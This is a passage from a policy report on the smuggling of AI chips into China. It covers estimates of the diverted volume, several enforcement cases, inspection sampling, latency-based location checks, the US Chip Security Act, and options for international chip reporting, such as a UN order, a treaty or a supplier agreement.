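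Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, where a faster chip counts as more than one H100, and its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

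Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, first from chips diverted out of legal trade and then from sales in China. For the first estimate, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which brought it to about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use a seller, for a total of about 700,000.

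The allowance for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's central guess was that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 diverted chips, the true total would be 1 million at a 10 per cent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 per cent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the allegations, and no court has yet tested most of the evidence in either.

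| Who made the estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, projected forward the 2024 figure by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method of counting sellers. Some of the original evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips that CNAS (2025) found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock,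 and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

### What Chinese records add

Anyone can make a cruder version of the joint unit's comparison from published trade statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* did this for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China.

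In Iraq's case, the importer usually had more reason than the exporter to hide a purchase. With AI chips, the exporter has more reason to hide the sale, because an exporter who declares the chips truthfully to Malaysian customs may lose the shipment. An importer in China has less reason to lie because selling controlled chips is legal there, so Chinese records are useful even if China never joins a reporting system.

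The Super Micro allegations imply a price of about $31,000 a chip. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. But trade totals also differ for harmless reasons, as declarations of traded chemicals do. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and the two countries may treat goods in transit differently. A gap this large justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show which shipments to investigate.

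C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, looked instead for individual shipments and found 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, so it could have missed chips declared under a vague description such as "computer parts". It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts.

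### Three cases

In most known cases, an intermediary buys the chips, names a false end user or conceals the real one, and re-exports them. In February 2025, for example, Singapore police arrested three men over the sale of servers that later went to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute. US authorities have arrested the owner of a Californian company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

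Neither arrest is a conviction, and the same caution applies to much of what follows.

| Case | Legal status in early December 2026 | What two compulsory reports would probably have shown | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | One guilty plea, two defendants still facing charges | A match on false papers, then no report | Asking where the buyer could run so many servers |
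| Megaspeed | Criminal investigation, no public charges | Matching reports of the imports | Comparing total imports with a count of the chips |
| Malaysian seizures | Customs seized the goods | A mismatch if the sender reported honestly, otherwise no report | Opening the crates |

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send American AI servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The scheme alleged in the indictment began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion of technology from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). A CNN story carried by the Californian television station KEYT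 reports that the defendants allegedly placed orders through a company in Southeast Asia to hide the destination.

Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). A Super Micro co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro said it was cooperating with the investigation.

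If the allegations are right, comparing reports would have revealed nothing wrong with the first shipment. The American exporter would have reported selling servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that company would have reported receiving servers with the same serial numbers. Only the stated end user would have been false, and neither company would have reported the second shipment, to China.

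The size of the orders was a better clue. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as alleging that the company could not store or use the quantities it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 80,000 chips. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of power, so an official could have asked for the data centre's address and looked at a satellite photograph of the site.

A visit might have been less reliable, because the alleged scheme included dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors, according to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Justice Department release copied by MCAC, a Maryland agency. An inspector who only counts server cases will count the dummies too. Telling them apart requires having the servers switched on and querying the chips inside for their identifiers.

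Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, has imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. According to press reporting cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia later catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks with only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been somewhere Nvidia did not look. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

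*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The officials later inspected the company, and the Justice Department took over the case as a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. As of 1 December 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings.

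Megaspeed and its suppliers could have reported every import correctly, and all their forms would have matched. The gap appears only when somebody compares the total imported with the chips on site. A chip registry therefore needs regular stock declarations, like Iraq's half-yearly ones, because a company that has secretly passed on its chips will not file a transfer report.

**The Malaysian seizures.** In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's permit rule followed in July. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components" and were bound for elsewhere in Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). That autumn Malaysia seized another $12.2 million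 of servers, which had been declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

If the country that sent the June shipment had reported 72 AI servers, Malaysia would have had no matching import report, and its officers could have stopped the goods before they left again. If the sender had used the false description for both export and import, there would have been no report to compare. A registry could still have led officials to the chips' last recorded holder. Officials might also have questioned the price, since each "component" was worth about 232,000 Singapore dollars.

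### How many chips inspectors have to check

If 2 per cent of the chips at a large data centre are missing, a chip picked at random has a 98 per cent chance of being there. The chance that 150 such chips are all there is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent, so 150 checks find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the missing share gives roughly the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection. Here, three divided by 0.02 is 150.

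The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site if it holds many times more chips than the inspectors check. Inspectors need very few checks to detect a large gap. Megaspeed's reported gap was 37 per cent of its imports, and if those chips really were missing, ten random checks would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

But the calculation assumes that inspectors choose individual chips at random, recognise every fake and find no innocent gaps. It gives much worse results when those assumptions fail:

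| Situation | Chance that the inspectors find at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent missing, 150 random checks | 95 per cent |
| The same, but dummies replace the missing chips and inspectors recognise only half of them | 78 per cent |
| The owner has removed 2 per cent of the racks, and inspectors check two whole racks of 72 chips | 4 per cent |
| Nobody has diverted anything, but 0.5 per cent of the chips are away for unrecorded repairs, 150 random checks | 53 per cent |

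Checking two whole racks means less walking, but it provides only two independent checks rather than 144, because the chips in a rack would be removed together. Chips out for repair would make about half of all honest sites fail the test, so inspectors should treat a single missing chip as a reason to ask for repair records and check more chips.

Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to choose from, because they can discover that a listed chip is missing but not that the owner has an unlisted one in another building. And they have to arrive without much warning. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved mentions "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require surprise, so an owner could clear away evidence before the auditors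 came. UNSCOM made some of its visits in Iraq unannounced to prevent this.

### Measuring how far away a chip can be

Location verification could show whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, without anyone going there. It relies on how long the chip takes to answer a message.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay.

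If a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away by fibre. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. The owner could not record an answer in advance, because the number changes every time. A second machine in Johor could not answer for the chip without its key, and passing the question on to China would add to the delay.

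The measurement gives only a maximum distance, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 50 kilometres away might take 4 milliseconds to answer, which would show only that it was within 400 kilometres. Signals travel faster by radio than through optical fibre, so a careful operator would allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond instead of 100.

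In Johor this still easily rules out China, but in Hanoi a 4-millisecond answer would not, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away. The operator could place several servers around the claimed location and combine their measurements, but the method is better at telling countries apart than buildings. A chip moved to another data centre in the same city would probably pass.

A slow reply is also weak evidence that a chip has moved, since a busy network can delay replies. Sending many requests and using the fastest reply reduces this problem. Silence is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, in a repair shop or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. The sensible response to a long silence is to treat it like a missing import report and ask the owner to explain, with an inspection if the explanation is poor. The whole method depends on the chip's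 key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can have a machine in Johor reply while the chip is used in China.

### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act would make checks like these compulsory for exported chips but would not necessarily require location signals. The draft allows facility inspections, statements by companies or location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee text that Rehman quotes leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Company statements would be a poor choice, since smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly produced false documents with ease.

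Chip makers have publicly doubted that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill would work, but his account is plausible because the principle is simple. The harder engineering problems are protecting the keys and dealing with chips that don't respond.

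Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their own chips. Because the software is optional, smugglers will not install it, though it can help honest owners find misplaced hardware.

China objects on different grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained security "backdoors", and referred to American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's complaint about a group of chip measures that included the Act. The fear of backdoors is not unreasonable, because a customer cannot easily tell whether software that reports a chip's location does anything else. A published design that outsiders could test, with no way to switch the chip off, would address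 some of that concern, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to the export controls themselves.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Leaders had not yet released the final text, so the list of permitted checks could still change.

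### Computing rented from abroad

A chip can be at its registered location while someone in another country uses it. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the story. If the story is true, both shipment reports for those chips could have been accurate, and a location check would have correctly placed the chips in Malaysia. Even a record of internet traffic might have revealed little, since the engineers carried the data by hand.

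The US limit on such rentals, 12 million TPP without a licence, applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could apparently rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unlinked sites, about 7,000 H100s in total, without exceeding the limit. Someone would have to add up each customer's rentals across all the sites to notice this. That total could still miss chips rented through front companies, which can rent chips as easily as they can buy them.

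Some rentals begin with a sale inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based there had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The first sale is not an export, and if the buyer then leases the chips without moving them, there is no shipment to report.

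A finished AI model sometimes contains evidence of the chips used to develop it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found what they consider fingerprints of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. Such evidence could reveal a developer's use of restricted chips even when all the paperwork is in order. But a developer who rented the chips legally in Malaysia might leave the same traces as one who bought them from a smuggler, so investigators would still need to find out where the chips were used.

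### Chips made at home and chips bought earlier

Import and export reports also don't cover chips that a country makes and uses itself. For China this gap is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Reports of memory sales could therefore give some warning, because large unexplained deliveries to China would suggest that Huawei was about to make more chips than expected. The reports would not include memory made in China.

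A system based only on exports would have a larger gap in the United States. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10 per cent in China. American import reports would cover chips arriving from Taiwan, but not their later sale between American companies. This gap matters little for keeping chips out of China, but it matters a great deal for any agreement that limits AI development in all countries.

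The reports would also omit chips bought before reporting began. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, China already held smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It had also legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 more before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Owners of smuggled chips would have no reason to declare them to a new registry.

The makers' sales records are the best place to start, because Nvidia could supply lists of serial numbers like the one that helped UNSCOM account for Iraq's missiles. The operator could then cross off each chip that its present owner declares and an inspector confirms. But there are far more chips than missiles, and people scrap chips without keeping the remains. If makers had sold 10 million chips and owners could account for 95 per cent, half a million would still be unaccounted for, enough to fill a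 data centre larger than Colossus 2.

This problem shrinks over time but doesn't disappear. Chips break and newer ones are faster, so a hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. But a government worried about one secret project would still care about 50,000 old chips in one building.

### Changes of use inside a declared data centre

An operator can repurpose a data centre faster than Iraq repurposed its foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, because the operator only has to load different software. No chip moves or changes hands, so shipment reports and location checks don't reveal the change.

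A data centre's power and network records can hint at what its chips are being used for. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while work for ordinary users tends to rise and fall during the day. An inspector with access to these records might notice that a centre declared for customer service was running steadily all night. There might be an innocent explanation, such as customers in another time zone, or the operator might be mixing several kinds of work to hide one of them.

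To settle the question, the inspector would have to see records of which programs ran on which chips, and might have to rerun part of the work to check them. Companies will resist this much more than a count of serial numbers, because the records contain their own secrets and their customers' data.

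## Who could require such reports

Companies and governments have reasons to keep their chip purchases private, so a reporting system needs someone with the power to demand the reports. Resolution 1051 relied on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council respond to threats to peace with orders that every UN member must obey. The Council could issue a similar order for AI chips, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto it.

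### What Chapter VII added

The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) combines orders with requests. It "decides" that all states "shall" notify the joint unit of planned sales and report attempts to evade the system, but only "calls upon" them to change their national procedures to make this possible. A government that changed nothing might have had no legal way to make its companies report. Russia, for instance, had no regulation against breaking the embargo until November 1997. The resolution also set no penalty for a supplier government that failed to report, and only Iraq risked losing goods.

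Even so, the order imposed a new kind of obligation on countries that had done nothing wrong. According to the record of the UN Security Council's 1996 debate, Germany's ambassador argued that keeping banned weapons from Iraq justified the new obligations on other states. Egypt called those obligations unprecedented, and said it had taken into account that Iraq had already accepted Resolution 715. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy had sponsored the draft. Experts from several countries, including the permanent members, had spent two years commenting on the design, and the American delegate called the participating states its co-drafters.

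Iraq was in no position to resist, because it had lost a war and was under embargo, and the inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere at any time. In practice, Iraq limited their access. It cited their mandate's mention of respect for its sovereignty to challenge visits to "sensitive" sites, and it refused entry to some presidential ones. UNMOVIC warned that many of its lessons might not apply to other inspection systems, and thought the power to go anywhere was unlikely to be a model for future ones. No government with a large AI industry would accept that power today without a similar defeat.

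### Why the permanent members had to agree

UNMOVIC wrote that UN inspections could be effective only if the Security Council's permanent members were united and supported them. It added that the inspected country would probably exploit any split.

The votes on Iraq fit this. All fifteen members voted for Resolution 1051. In December 1999 the Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, through Resolution 1284. France, Russia and China abstained, even though, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the United States had softened the text to address French and Russian concerns. Resolution 1284 was just as binding, yet Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost three years. It let them back in after the Council had voted unanimously for Resolution 1441 and while the United States was threatening to invade. The threat probably mattered more than the vote, so a united Council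 may have been necessary but not enough.

### Why independence affects reporting

Governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, and paid for them. This gave UNSCOM experts it could not have hired, but it created what UNMOVIC called a strong perception that the United States, and perhaps to a lesser degree Britain, influenced the commission. Iraq accused UNSCOM of collecting intelligence that others might use against it, and for a time banned American inspectors.

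UNMOVIC's staff worked for the UN instead, on long-term contracts at headquarters and short-term ones for inspections. This reduced the influence of the governments that had lent staff, but the Security Council kept tighter control of UNMOVIC than it had of UNSCOM. The Washington Institute reported that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control specialists out of UNMOVIC. An inspection body can therefore lose independence to the governments that supervise it as well as to those that supply its staff.

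With chips, this could make companies report less. Suppose a Chinese company has to give a UN office the serial numbers and locations of 100,000 Huawei chips. If American officials on loan ran the office, the company would assume that the US government was reading the list, and it might send a vague report or none. The office could not tell whether the company was hiding chips or just distrusted the office. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese staff, since the reports would reveal where their largest data centres were and who used them.

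The office should therefore employ its own staff and hold as little information as it can. It needs serial numbers, quantities and locations to match two reports, but not prices. Each government could keep customers' names in a sealed annex, which inspectors would open only if something failed to match. But the office would probably struggle to hire people who understand AI chips, because most of them work for the companies that file the reports.

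### The case for and against a Security Council order

A Security Council order would bind every supplier state, including those that would never sign an agreement, and all reports would go to one office. It would also take effect quickly. Supplier governments began reporting sales to Iraq six months after the Council adopted Resolution 1051, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force more than four years after it opened for signature.

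Resolution 1051 covered sales to one country, and most governments could easily comply because their companies sold Iraq few of the listed goods. A similar system for chips would require every country with a data centre to report its own purchases, so the Security Council's members would be imposing the duty on themselves. The United States would have by far the most to report, and it could veto a resolution requiring this.

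The Council has imposed duties on all states before. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, partly through export controls. But it asked governments to report on their laws, not on each shipment, and it did not set up inspections. The permanent members could accept a duty aimed at terrorists more easily than one that exposed their own industries.

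Egypt complained in 1996 that the mechanism had no time limit, and a chip reporting order could have the same problem. Any permanent member can veto an open-ended order, but it can also veto a later resolution to end one. A country that accepted permanent chip reporting could therefore need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to stop. A fixed term of, say, five years would avoid this, although a single veto could then end the system when it came up for renewal.

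Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory. A UN office would have to decide whether to accept reports directly from Taiwan, and China might insist that they go through its own officials. This problem can be worked around, since the IAEA inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not an IAEA member. But all the other chip reports depend on the packager's report, so negotiators would have to settle how Taiwan reports first.

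### Three alternatives

| Who requires the reports | Who would receive them | How they could protect secrets | What would follow a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | A UN office like the joint unit | The Council restricts the forms to the inspectors | Whatever the Council agrees on, subject to five vetoes |
| A few supplier states | A small shared office | Companies report to their own government, which passes on only what the office needs for matching | Suppliers stop selling to the buyer |
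| Treaty members | The treaty's own organisation | The treaty limits what staff and inspectors may see and copy | Questions, then an inspection, then loss of treaty rights |
| Each government separately | Its own licensing office | National secrecy laws, with agreements on what partners may see | Fines, prosecution and refused licences |

An agreement among the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could cover most of the AI chip trade. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese, and of the three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, two are South Korean and one is American. The three governments could make import reports a condition of sale, so that a buyer who failed to report one shipment would not get the next. The system would then have reports from both exporters and importers even if the buyer's government refused to take part.

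The Australia Group's controls on chemicals only partly worked against Iraq because Iraq could buy elsewhere. A buyer of advanced AI chips has far fewer suppliers to choose from, apart from smugglers. But this agreement would not cover chips that China makes for itself, and it would cover American data centres only if the United States chose to report them. China would also see the agreement as one more export control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations with people in China's AI industry, found that export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies had replaced tariffs as their main grievance.

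**A treaty with reciprocal declarations** is the only option that would have the United States and China declare their chips on the same terms without a Council order. UNMOVIC thought it always better to set up inspections cooperatively, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, than under the threat of force. It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors to verify their declarations. Those inspections went ahead without incident.

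The two countries could also exchange lists directly. Under New START, a 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile an identifying number and told each other when missiles moved. But chips, unlike those missiles, are sold to private customers, so exchanging lists would show each government the other's AI industry, company by company. An independent organisation would therefore be a better recipient, though the two countries might disagree about which one. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) describes the launch in July 2026 of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China might want reports to go there, and the United States would be unlikely to agree.

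Enforcement is the weak part of a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can suspend a violator's rights and take grave cases to the Security Council, where the permanent members could again veto action. If the United States or China broke a chip treaty, the other's main remedy would be to stop complying too. Timely inspections would still help each side know when it needed to respond. A treaty would also need a rule for smuggled chips that China already holds. If US prosecutors could use a first declaration to trace the smugglers, the chips' owners would have a strong reason to leave them out. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might therefore produce a more accurate inventory.

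**National licensing with shared data** requires the least new law, because governments already collect much of the information. If the United States and Malaysia, for example, compared their licence and permit records by serial number, they could find some of the gaps that the joint unit used to look for.

Governments would probably share such data only with countries they trust. Each government would also decide what to leave out, and no independent office would check. A supplier agreement combined with shared licensing data is the most practical way to catch smugglers, because the governments that control production could start without China's consent. It would be of little use for an agreement in which the United States and China both limit their own AI development, since China would have no reason to believe American figures that only America's partners could see.

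### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Liberia's ambassador argued more broadly that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's remit (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Either argument could support the use of Chapter VII, but neither country proposed using it.

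The permanent members disagreed about who should set the rules. France wanted countries to write them together within the UN and build a global system for governing AI, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Britain called for safe AI and transparent AI companies. Russia held that each state should decide its own controls, which would rule out a compulsory international registry. The US delegate, Michael Kratsios, insisted that talks between countries must not become "global governance" of AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

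China's position was closer to France's. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by supporting oversight in general while the United States is certain to object, and this support does not mean China would let inspectors count Huawei's chips.

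Most of the reporting that speakers asked for concerned accidents and misuse. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast incident reporting (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed systems for evaluating and verifying AI models' capabilities. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

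The United States and China made some progress on their own. In September they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two countries remained rivals over chip controls, and the United States had tightened its own three days before the meeting.

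China is also tightening its export controls. On 16 October its government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data and restrict exports of design technology for AI chips with stacked or closely packed parts. It would exempt technology already public through, for example, open-source releases or academic papers.

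The draft covers know-how leaving China, so it would not produce a count of the chips China imports or makes for itself. But it does include a form of notification, as exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). China and the United States therefore both collect reports from their own exporters, each for its own use.

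As of early December 2026, no government or UN body is known to have officially proposed international reporting of AI chips. The detailed plans for a registry still come from researchers and campaigners.
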